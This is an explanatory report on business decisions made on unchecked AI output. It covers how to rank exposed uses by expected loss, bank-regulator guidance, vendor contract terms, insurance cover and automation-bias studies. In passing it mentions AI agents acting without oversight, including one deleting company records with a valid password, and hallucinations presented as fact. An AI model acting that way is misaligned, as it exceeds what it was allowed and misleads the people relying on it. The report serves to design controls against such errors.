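# Business decisions made on unchecked AI output: which functions are most exposed and what controls each needs

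## What it means to act on AI output without an independent check

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters and reports, summarise documents, score applicants and transactions, and recommend what to do next. Some also let the system issue refunds, change settings or place orders itself. AI output is anything an AI system produces that someone can act on, including the actions it takes. Much of it is right, and many of the mistakes are trivial. Losses occur when an error is material, meaning it would change the decision or cause loss if acted on, and nobody independent of the system checks for it before the output takes effect.

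About 55% of US workers said in March 2026 that they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). It is harder to tell how many of them check the output, partly because people mean very different things by checking.

### Three routes from output to decision

The simplest way to act on unchecked AI output is adoption, where a person uses the output after barely reading it or not reading it at all. For example, a product manager asks a chatbot how large a market is and copies the figure into a slide. The board then sets a budget from the slide, though nobody decided to trust the figure.

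Nominal human approval of AI output can look like an independent check without being one. Suppose an AI tool rates new suppliers as low or high risk, and a purchasing supervisor must approve each rating. The queue holds 200 suppliers, nearly all rated low, and the supervisor approves them a page at a time. The company's records now show 200 human reviews. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, help explain why such reviews catch so few errors.

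In direct execution, an AI system acts on its own output without any person involved. These systems are often called agents, meaning AI systems that carry out several steps and act in other systems instead of only answering. For example, a retailer's stock agent reads the sales data, forecasts demand and sends a purchase order to a supplier overnight, before any employee has seen it. The order is a commitment, which is an act that binds the company or is hard to undo.

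Adoption is probably the hardest of these for a company to find, since it leaves no approval record and often no log. Employees also conceal it. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 57% of employees who use AI admitted to using it in non-transparent ways, such as presenting its output as their own work. A manager who signs off a colleague's memo may therefore be approving AI output without knowing it.

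### What makes a check independent

An independent check is a test of an output, before it takes effect, by a person or process that meets three conditions:

- It did not produce the output. Whoever produced it tends to bring the same misunderstanding to the second look.
- It consults evidence other than the output. Without that, a checker can notice that a text contradicts itself, but not that it contradicts the contract, the ledger or the law.
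- It can stop the action. A review that finds the error after the money has gone may help next time, but it does nothing for this payment.

The definition leaves room for machines. A script that compares every invoice with the purchase order and blocks those that differ meets all three conditions, while a person who clicks "approve" may meet only two. Bank guidance on models has a related idea, "effective challenge". Applied to four things that people commonly call checking, the conditions give these results:

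| What happens | Did not produce the output | Consults other evidence | Can stop the action | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person rereads their own AI draft | No | No | Yes | No |
| A person asks the same model to confirm its answer | No | Usually not | No | No |
| A colleague signs without opening the sources | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A clerk looks up every cited source | Yes | Yes | Only if the clerk can hold the document | Yes, for the citations |

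Rereading by the person who requested the draft, as in the first row, is not an independent check even though the model wrote it, because that person framed the request, chose what to paste in and accepted the result as an answer. If the request rested on a mistake, the mistake is still there on rereading. An expert's memory provides some outside evidence, so an expert will catch more than a novice, but memory is little help in checking whether clause 14.3 of a particular contract says what the draft says it does.

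If a model confirms its answer when asked whether it is sure, that is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the confirmation comes from the same system, usually with the first answer still in front of it. The check is much better if the model can search and opens the original documents, though it is still reviewing its own work. Using a different company's model avoids that problem, but the second model also needs sources other than the answer, since two models trained on much the same material can make the same error.

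Of the cases that lack an independent check, a colleague's signature is the most likely to mislead an auditor, because the document carries two names and the second person could have refused to sign.

A clerk who checks the citations in an AI draft is making an independent check, but a limited one. Looking up each source will reveal any that do not exist, and reading the cited passages will reveal any that do not support the draft's claims. Neither step will reveal an important source that the draft left out or a wrong sum elsewhere in the text. If a company records only that a document "was checked", it cannot tell later which kinds of error the check could have caught.

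### Why fluent output hides errors

A hallucination is content that an AI system invents and presents as fact, such as a court case, a product feature or a line in a medical history. A language model writes by adding words that its training has made likely, so its sentences read smoothly whether or not they are true. An invented reference therefore has an author, a year and a plausible title, like the real ones next to it. Careless human work often contains typos, gaps or a figure marked "check this", and experienced reviewers learn to slow down when they see these signs. AI text mostly lacks them. A score gives reviewers even less to inspect, because a risk rating of 0.82 looks the same even if the system has read the wrong file.

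People seem to know that AI output can be well written and still wrong, but some rely on mistakes being noticeable. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They found that 30% thought generative AI never makes typing or grammatical errors, while only 11% thought it never gets facts wrong. When asked about their own habits, 11% of those who gave a usable answer said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this trigger fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. In a business, those errors are also the most likely to reach a decision.

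### Why a lower error rate does not end the problem

AI systems have improved quickly, and it is tempting to expect the problem to shrink with each new model. Whether it does depends on more than the model. If errors are spread evenly between the outputs that staff check and those they do not, then

errors that take effect = volume × error rate × (1 − share checked × detection rate)

where the error rate counts material errors only, and the detection rate is the share of them that a check catches before the output takes effect.

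A hypothetical department acts on 1,000 AI outputs a month, of which 5% contain a material error. Staff check 80% of the outputs and catch three-quarters of the errors in those they check, so they stop 30 of the 50 errors and 20 take effect. A year later, a better model has cut the error rate to 2%, and the department, pleased with it, acts on 4,000 outputs a month, which contain 80 errors. With the same checking, 32 take effect. If staff have also relaxed and check only a quarter of the outputs, 65 take effect, more than three times as many as before, even though the model's error rate has fallen by more than half.

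AI use at work is growing. Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% of all workers used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The share of employees whose organisation had adopted AI tools rose from 41% to 47% in a single quarter.

People plausibly check less as they come to trust the tool, but the evidence for this is less direct. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said that they checked at first, found the results good, and stopped. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG data, employees who trusted AI more at work engaged less critically with it, after allowing for their AI literacy and several other factors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) draws on an earlier survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, who found that people's confidence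 in their own ability to do the task and their confidence in the tool were associated in opposite directions with critical evaluation of output. These associations were measured at one moment, so they do not show the same person growing careless over time. Trust also does not always grow with use. Between 2022 and 2024, use at work rose, but employees' trust in AI for work fell meaningfully in 10 of the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both years. The team thinks that people had run into errors and adjusted.

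Time pressure discourages checking, whatever people believe about the tool. Among US workers who had used AI in the previous week, a quarter told the U.S. Census Bureau that it had saved them less than an hour, and another 31% said one to two hours. Checking sources carefully can easily take an hour. One respondent in Kelley's survey explained why they didn't check: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

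### How often output goes unchecked

The most recent figures come from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development and use of AI, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 1,106 employed US adults between July 10 and 19, 2026. The respondents belong to a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling addresses, which makes it more representative than a panel of volunteers. The margin of error for the whole sample is 3 percentage points (Ipsos, 2026). It is wider for the questions on AI output, which concern only those who use AI. Epoch AI reports that 469 respondents had used it for work in the previous seven days.

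Epoch AI asked workers whether they used AI for each of ten common work tasks, such as analysing data or maintaining records, and how much they edited the output. Across these tasks, workers used 66% of outputs with at most minor revisions, including 6% with no changes. They made larger revisions to 27% and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

The 66% figure is about editing, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of AI output goes unchecked. Checking means comparing the output with something else, and it may not lead to any edits. An analyst who traces every number in a summary back to the accounts and finds them all correct will edit nothing, just like an analyst who never looked. Heavy editing doesn't show that someone checked either, because a person can rewrite every sentence for tone and leave a false figure in place. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing is not a direct measure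 of output quality. The 66% is best read as the share of output where unchecked use could be happening, though the other third may also contain unchecked errors.

In the same survey, one in five respondents said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. This result may matter more for control. When one person did the work and another received it, at least two people had a chance to notice a mistake. Handing the task to AI removes one of them, and usually nobody decides to replace the checking that person did.

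An earlier survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG included a direct question about evaluating AI output. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). Of the employees who use AI, 66% had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. The 66% includes anyone who had ever done this, so it doesn't measure the share of outputs that go unchecked. Over half (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The researchers suspect that the answers understate the problem, since people dislike admitting to carelessness even anonymously. The tools of late 2024 were also much weaker than today's, and habits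 may have changed in either direction.

Kelley and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked an open question about whether, why and how people check AI output. Of 890 usable replies, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources, the method closest to an independent check. That figure is a minimum, because people don't list everything they do in a short survey answer. The respondents were members of the public, many of whom use AI for entertainment or private questions. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which sells AI tools.

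Employers give the most reassuring picture. In the *AI Adoption Research Report* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 84% of businesses that use AI reported at least some human input or checking of its outputs or decisions. Interviewers collected the answers by telephone, so each answer is one person's account of a whole firm. "At least some" would also cover the purchasing supervisor with the 200 suppliers. The British and Melbourne figures can easily both be true, because most firms have a person somewhere in the process and most people in that position have at some time let output through without evaluating it.

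None of these surveys shows how often someone other than the producer compared an output with outside evidence while it could still be stopped. Surveys of workers also miss most direct execution, because workers cannot report on outputs they never saw. A company that wants to know its own rate will have to measure it, for instance by sampling last month's decisions and recording who opened which source, and when, for each one.

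Training and sector are poor guides to where such a company should look. In the Melbourne data, employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often employees used AI. With the same adjustment, the researchers found no difference in complacent or inappropriate use between industries. Their measure is broad and includes uploading confidential data as well as skipping evaluation. Still, if people in finance are about as careless with AI as people in retail, the differences in risk must come mostly from how much AI output each function acts on, how much harm an error does there, and whether the output is checked before the company commits to a decision.

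## How to find and rank the exposed uses

A company can estimate how much AI output each function acts on, what an error costs there and how many errors its checks catch, but only for the uses it knows about. The work therefore starts with a list and goes in this order:

1. List every use of AI, including AI features inside bought software.
2. Trace each use to the first commitment that its output leads to.
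3. Write down who could stop that commitment, and what evidence they would look at.
4. Score the use by its expected yearly loss.
5. Rank the uses, then look for any whose worst loss the company could not absorb, whatever its average.

### Listing the uses

Each entry should describe a use rather than a tool. A recruiter who writes job adverts and an accountant who looks up tax rules may share one chatbot subscription, but a mistake will cost the business much more in one use than in the other.

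The search can start with purchasing records, but they miss many uses of AI. A supplier can add AI functions to a product the company already owns, and National Law Review warns that a bank may not notice how this changes its risk. Many software vendors also build on another company's model. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's note for banks, points out that a bank may then depend on an AI provider it has no contract with. So someone has to read the release notes of the main business systems and ask each vendor which features produce text, scores or actions, and whose model runs them.

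Software that staff build themselves never passes through purchasing, and it is becoming more common. In a McKinsey survey described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it in-house with AI coding tools.

Employees' own use of AI is harder to find because many of them hide it. Going through each team's letters, reports and decisions from last month and asking how each one was made probably works better than asking people whether they use AI. The company should first promise not to punish anyone for their answers.

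Agents are worth checking early because they can make commitments while nobody is watching. In the McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026, respondents most often reported scaling agents (going beyond trials and pilots) in IT, software engineering and knowledge management (finding and organising what the company already knows). Consumer goods and retail companies, however, most often use agents in marketing and sales, while advanced manufacturers use them in production and the supply chain. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller ones, the figure stayed at 22%.

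These figures show where agents are common, not where they do harm. They also mostly reflect the views of senior staff. Of the respondents who use AI in their own work, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may not know what a junior analyst has automated.

### From the output to the first commitment

Most AI output has no effect until someone uses it, so tracing it means following it to the first step that the company can't easily take back. For example, an internal search agent might answer a question about discount policy, and a salesperson might copy the answer into a quote that the customer accepts. The quote is the first step that is hard to take back. IT owns the agent, but sales bears the loss if the answer is wrong, so a list that records only the tool's owner will put the risk in the wrong department.

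Here are four entries from an invented company's list:

| Use | First commitment | Who could stop it | What that person looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drafting tool writes court filings | A lawyer files the document | The supervising lawyer | The draft |
| A chatbot answers customers | The customer receives a promise | Nobody | Nothing |
| Invoice software reads suppliers' bills and sets the amount to pay | The bank sends the money | A payments clerk | The amount on the screen, which came from the same software |
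| A meeting tool writes minutes, a feature that arrived in an update | A sales manager confirms a discount that the minutes mention | The sales manager | The minutes, and memory |

None of the four uses has an independent check. In three of them, a person could reject the output but has little or nothing to compare it with.

The record should also include how much time the reviewer has for each decision. A clerk who approves 200 payments an hour has 18 seconds for each, enough to notice a $4 million payment to a stationery supplier but not to open the bill. Greenberg Traurig says that to be of any use, a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity, and the authority to reject or halt an action. If one of these is missing, the company should assume for now that the review catches nothing.

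Traces go out of date when people start using the output differently. A summary that an analyst once read for background may, six months later, go straight into a credit decision, even though the tool and prompt are the same. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), another law firm's guide, quotes US bank examiners' advice that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it becomes "customer-facing or decision-relevant". Each entry therefore needs an owner who reports such changes.

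### Scoring a use

The score is an ordinary expected value:

expected yearly loss = n × p × (1 − d) × c

Here n is the number of outputs the company acts on in a year, p is the share with a material error, d is the detection rate across all n outputs, including those nobody checks, and c is the average cost of an error nobody catches.

The table shows this calculation for three uses. All the figures are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates of what these errors cost in practice.

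| Use | n | p | c | Errors a year | Loss with d = 0 | Loss with d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | 200 | 5% | $20,000 | 10 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Customer chats | 500,000 | 1% | $15 | 5,000 | $75,000 | $15,000 |
| Supplier invoices | 20,000 | 0.5% | $4,000 | 100 | $400,000 | $80,000 |

The invoices rank first even though they have the lowest error rate, and the chats rank last even though they produce fifty times as many errors as the invoices. Ranking by error rate would put the filings first, and ranking by number of complaints would probably put the chats first.

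Giving all three uses the same check does not change their order, because it cuts every loss by four-fifths. The order can change when the checks differ. If the company puts a check with d = 0.8 on the invoices alone, their loss falls to $80,000 and the filings, still at $200,000, move to the top. The company therefore needs to redo the ranking after every new check.

By the same figures, checking an output saves p × d × c on average, which is $800 for a filing, $16 for an invoice and 12 cents for a chat. An hour of a junior lawyer's time per filing may well pay for itself. Paying someone to read a chat costs more than 12 cents, so checks on chats have to be automatic or limited to the few that include a promise of money.

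Few companies know their error rate p, and c is often a guess. Trying a range of values shows whether the uncertainty affects the ranking. If the error rate for filings is between 1% and 10%, the loss is between $40,000 and $400,000, and the filings could rank anywhere from last to level with the invoices. In that case, the next step is to check 50 or 100 past filings against their sources. If the ranking stays the same across the range, a rough guess is good enough. The detection rate d also needs measuring, for instance by planting known errors. Until then, d = 0 is the safe value to use.

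### When another measure changes the order

An average loss can obscure a single loss large enough to close the company, and it can include money that is recovered a week later. The next table ranks the same three uses in four ways, still assuming no check. The additional figures are also invented.

| Use | Expected yearly loss | Worst single error | Yearly loss if suppliers return 90% of overpayments | One fault in every output for a month |
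|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | $200,000 (2nd) | $2 million (1st) | $200,000 (1st) | $333,000 (3rd) |
| Customer chats | $75,000 (3rd) | $5,000 (3rd) | $75,000 (2nd) | $625,000 (2nd) |
| Supplier invoices | $400,000 (1st) | $250,000 (2nd) | $40,000 (3rd) | $6.7 million (1st) |

Ranking by worst single loss puts the filings first, assuming one bad filing could lose a $2 million case. A large company can absorb that loss and may reasonably rank by average loss instead. The average hardly matters to a firm with $1 million in the bank, because that single loss is twice what it has.

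The ranking changes when errors can be reversed. If the $4,000 is the amount overpaid and suppliers return nine-tenths of it, the real cost of an invoice error is $400, and invoices drop from first place to last. Recovery takes staff time, which also belongs in c. It also depends on who received the money, since a long-standing supplier will usually credit the next bill but a fraudster won't.

The formula handles repeated faults worst. An estimate of p from an ordinary month treats errors as scattered, with one wrong invoice in 200, but a changed template or a model update can make the software misread every invoice in the same way until someone notices. No sample from a normal month would contain such a fault. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands of customers, while a bad email from one employee reaches one. If a repeated fault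 affects the invoices once in 20 years and lasts a month, it adds about $330,000 to the average yearly loss, nearly as much as all the ordinary errors together.

How long a fault lasts matters as much as how many outputs it affects. If accountants reconcile payments against bills every second day, they will stop the invoice fault after it has cost about $440,000. A chatbot that misstates the refund policy for a month costs more than that, even at $15 per wrong answer.

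A fault in a shared model can also affect every use that depends on it, so the list should record which company's model each use runs on. Three uses in the middle of the ranking may together belong at the top if they all run on the same model.

A workable rule is to rank uses by expected loss, then move to the top every use whose worst single error or month-long fault would cost more than a limit the finance director has set in advance. With a limit of $1 million, the filings and the invoices both go to the top, for different reasons, and the chats come after them.

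### How US bank regulators rank AI uses

Banks have ranked their models by risk for years, so their regulators' documents are a useful comparison. Regulators published two in 2026, both non-binding.

The earlier one is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on April 17, 2026, with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. A "model" here is a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as credit scores.

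The three regulators judge a model's materiality by its exposure and its purpose. They use "exposure" more narrowly than this report does, to mean how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, for example the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects. Purpose matters because a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. The regulators then combine materiality with the model's inherent risk, which grows with its complexity, its assumptions and the weaknesses of its data. In the formula, their exposure is close to n × c, and inherent risk drives p. They also ask banks to consider risk in aggregate, because several models may rest on the same data or assumptions and fail together. For models that don't matter much, they think it may be enough to know that the models exist and watch for when they start to matter, which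 is a sensible way to treat the lowest-ranked items on any list.

Their counterpart to d is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. These people examine the model, while an independent check examines an output. A model that passed every validation test can still score one applicant using another applicant's file, and no review of the model will stop the resulting loan.

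SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. In a footnote, the regulators call these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and say banks should let their general risk practices guide them in this area. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers had to sort out the questions about agents themselves.

The OCC filled part of that gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework its examiners can use to review generative and agentic AI in banks. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the current US administration's term, but it covers ordinary chatbots and payment software. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. It also suggests that banks may classify a use by its consequences, how much agency they have given the AI and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical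 sophistication. Greenberg Traurig's list of factors also includes reversibility, the system's permissions, the sensitivity of the data, and whether anyone can trace how an output was produced.

The OCC illustrates this with four tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out roughly as follows:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; large effect on money or customers | Agent that makes payments; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
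| 2, high | Acts directly, or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers; closing of money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision, and a person must approve first; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; people fully in control | Internal productivity tools; answers to general staff questions |

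General help with code is in Tier 4, but help with changes to internal code or data access is in Tier 2. Crowell & Moring conclude that a bank should classify a tool by what it can access and change, whatever its label.

The framework adds no legal requirements, and Crowell & Moring note that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. But existing law still applies to the underlying activity, and Jones Day expects examiners to refer to the framework in examinations (*OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*, 2026). A company outside banking is free to use the tiers.

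The OCC says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. In an invented example, a payment agent handles 50,000 payments a year with nobody checking them. It gets one in a thousand wrong, and each error costs $2,000. A drafting tool produces 10,000 internal documents, 5% of which contain a material error. Readers catch 90% of those errors, and each one they miss costs $100 in wasted work. The drafting tool's error rate is fifty times the agent's, but 50 errors take effect in each case, costing $100,000 for the agent and $5,000 for the drafting tool. The agent's errors take effect immediately, whereas an error in a draft does so only if readers miss it and someone acts on the draft.

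The tiers need less data than the formula, which makes them a good first sort for a company with 300 uses and no data on error rates. One weakness is that volume is not a separate factor, so a tool that runs ten times a year can land in the same tier as one that runs ten million times. Another is that the lower tiers assume that human review works. The court filings from the example come closest to Tier 3, since a lawyer must approve each one, while the chatbot belongs in Tier 2. Yet the filings have the higher expected loss, because the lawyer in the example reads the draft without opening the sources. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". A company that sorts by tier should check whether the review works before it assigns the tier.

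### Who bears the loss

The cost c should be what the company itself ends up paying. For most uses, it is safest to assume that neither the vendor nor an insurer will cover any of it.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a fair example of a vendor's position, limit each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude consequential losses, including lost profits, revenue and data. Anthropic doesn't warrant that outputs are accurate, and customers acknowledge that they should not rely on factual statements without checking them independently. The main exception is that Anthropic will defend paying customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property rights. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs are accurate, with human review where appropriate.

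If the company in the example paid $60,000 a year for its invoice software on terms like these, it could recover at most $60,000 of its $400,000 loss, even if it proved the vendor was at fault. The exclusions might well reduce that to nothing.

Liability caps are normal in software contracts, with or without AI. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack found caps in 88% of a sample of AI vendors' contracts, against 81% in the wider market for online software. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would work as documented, against 42% in the wider market. Large customers can sometimes negotiate. Mayer Brown suggests writing into the contract what an AI agent may and may not do, for instance that a customer service agent may book appointments but not waive fees, so that an action outside those limits counts as a breach.

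Insurance cover for losses caused by AI is less settled. Older liability policies mostly don't mention AI, so they may cover such losses. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have started to withdraw it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, produced exclusion forms for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), one form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only advertising injury, and a third applies to claims over finished products and completed work.

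"Arising out of" is broad wording. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. The exclusion could still apply to a later claim on that project. Rosanes also reports that Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance, counted 4,078 filing records for such exclusions up to July 31, 2026, with 2,369 already in force. These are records of insurers' filings with state regulators, not policies, so the count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

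General liability insurance would do little for an overpaid invoice, since it mainly covers injuries, damage and defamation. Exclusions in professional liability and directors' policies matter more for business decisions. The insurer W. R. Berkley has introduced one that Insurance Journal calls absolute. It applies to any use of AI, and even to a failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI. It is unclear how many policies will include such wording. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, the insurer AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to use it yet. In November 2026, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout of AI exclusions as limited. It advised policyholders to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data losses or professional services, which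 insurers can also apply to AI claims.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where an insurer had taken a public position, it claimed to cover the threat in 53% of cases and excluded it in 20%, and the rest were unclear. They treat the 53% as an upper bound because they worked from public material, including marketing. Eight products claimed to cover hallucination. Munich Re has offered a guarantee of model performance since 2018, the specialist firms Armilla and AIUC sell liability policies, and Munich Re's subsidiary HSB started one for small businesses in March 2026. Leung and colleagues found no product that claims to cover "shadow AI", the tools that employees use without approval, which is another reason to find those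 uses first.

A buyer should consider the limits of the new policies alongside the ranking. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for its declared purpose, and some exclude systems that the customer can't explain. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a cyber policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to assume that an intruder caused the loss, so they may not cover a company's own agent deleting records with a valid password. Cover is therefore most limited for direct execution, where errors take effect fastest.

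Insurers are most wary of the repeated fault. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across insurers' customers in this way, and some insurers exclude these events. A company should therefore enter the month-long fault in its ranking at full cost.

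### Why public cases are a poor guide

Managers who lack error rates of their own often turn to the news, where some functions appear far more often than others. The number of public cases depends on one more factor than the number of errors does:

public cases = n × p × (1 − d) × r

where r is the share of uncaught errors that become public. That share varies enormously. A false citation in a court filing goes to an opponent who has every reason to look it up and a judge who may sanction the lawyer in a published order. An overpaid invoice goes to a supplier, who may say nothing, and if the company does find the error it has no reason to announce it.

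In another invented example, lawyers let 1,000 AI errors through in a year and 30% become public, giving 300 public cases. Accountants let 100,000 through and one in 10,000 becomes public, giving 10. A reader of the public record would think the problem was thirty times as large in law, although the accountants let through a hundred times as many errors.

Case counts also leave out the total number of uses, so they can't show how often AI-assisted work fails. Those 300 cases would mean that 3% of AI-assisted filings went publicly wrong if there were 10,000 filings, but only 0.003% if there were 10 million. A rising count may reflect more use, more errors per use, or more people looking for errors.

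The most common type of AI failure differs between public records. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined both incident reports and US lawsuits. Misinformation dominated the incidents, while the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Each record reflects what its contributors care about, since journalists and researchers report false statements and rights holders with lawyers sue. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%, and a dispute over how a company built its model doesn't help a finance director judge the risk of AI errors in invoices.

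Public cases are still useful because they prove that an error can cause a loss in a particular way, which can add an entry nobody had thought of to the list. They also give some idea of c, although errors that reach a court or a newspaper probably cost more than the average error.

A company's own paperwork is a better source for n and p. Credit notes, reversed payments, amended filings, refunds after complaints and emergency software fixes all record errors that somebody found late. Sorting a year of these records by function, and by whether AI had a part in the original work, gives a first count of AI-related errors for each function. The count will be too low because it omits errors that nobody has found, and it will be lowest in functions where nobody looks for them. A function with heavy AI use and no recorded corrections should therefore be among the first to have a sample of its past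 outputs checked.

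## How to build a check that catches errors

A company that has ranked its uses can usually cut its losses fastest by raising the detection rate. It rarely controls the model's error rate, and it bought the tool for the volume. There are five main kinds of check, which catch different errors and cost money in different ways:

| Check | Catches best | Tends to miss | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
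| Expert review of every item | Errors of judgement; facts missing from the output | Plausible errors that the expert doesn't look up, and more of everything when time is short | Number of items × expert minutes |
| Review triggered by a threshold | Errors in the items that the rule selects | Errors in items that look safe under the rule | Number of items selected |
| Random sampling | Faults that affect many outputs | Most one-off errors | Size of the sample, whatever the volume |
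| Mechanical test against a trusted record | Any mismatch with a value in the record | Anything the record doesn't hold, and errors in the record itself | Setting up and maintaining the test |
| Review by another AI model | Errors that show up in the evidence it receives | Errors that both models make | Little per item, plus the time people spend on false alarms |

Any of these can be an independent check, though sampling protects only the items sampled. Human review is the place to start because most companies already have a person in the process, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight for some uses.

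### Why human reviewers miss errors

The clearest estimate of automation bias in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Next to each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

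The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that trained people with the evidence in front of them can follow a wrong suggestion. Its figures can't be used to estimate how many errors reviewers miss in a hospital, let alone in an accounts department. The researchers made up the suggestions themselves, the share of wrong ones was far higher than in systems that clinics use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The tendency to follow wrong advice may have little to do with machines, because Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians did about as badly when they thought the same wrong advice came from a human expert.

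Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but the size of the benefit varies between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

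Reviewers can also miss what the AI fails to mention. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and used a test set with unusually many AI errors. But the same could easily happen with a contract tool that highlights risky clauses, if the lawyer reads the highlighted ones closely and skims the rest.

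Most office checking looks more like the task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables from company reports, with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI". Participants had to say whether each figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of the misspelled numbers and about 77% of the numbers copied from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were on the screen. There were only a few tables of each kind, so the percentages depend partly on which tables the researchers chose.

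Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned half the participants to supply the right value whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer values, both wrong and right, so more of the wrong values got through, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Many approval screens also make rejecting more work than approving, because they require a written explanation to reject but only one click to approve. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI let more errors through than sceptics did, but those attitudes were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the difference.

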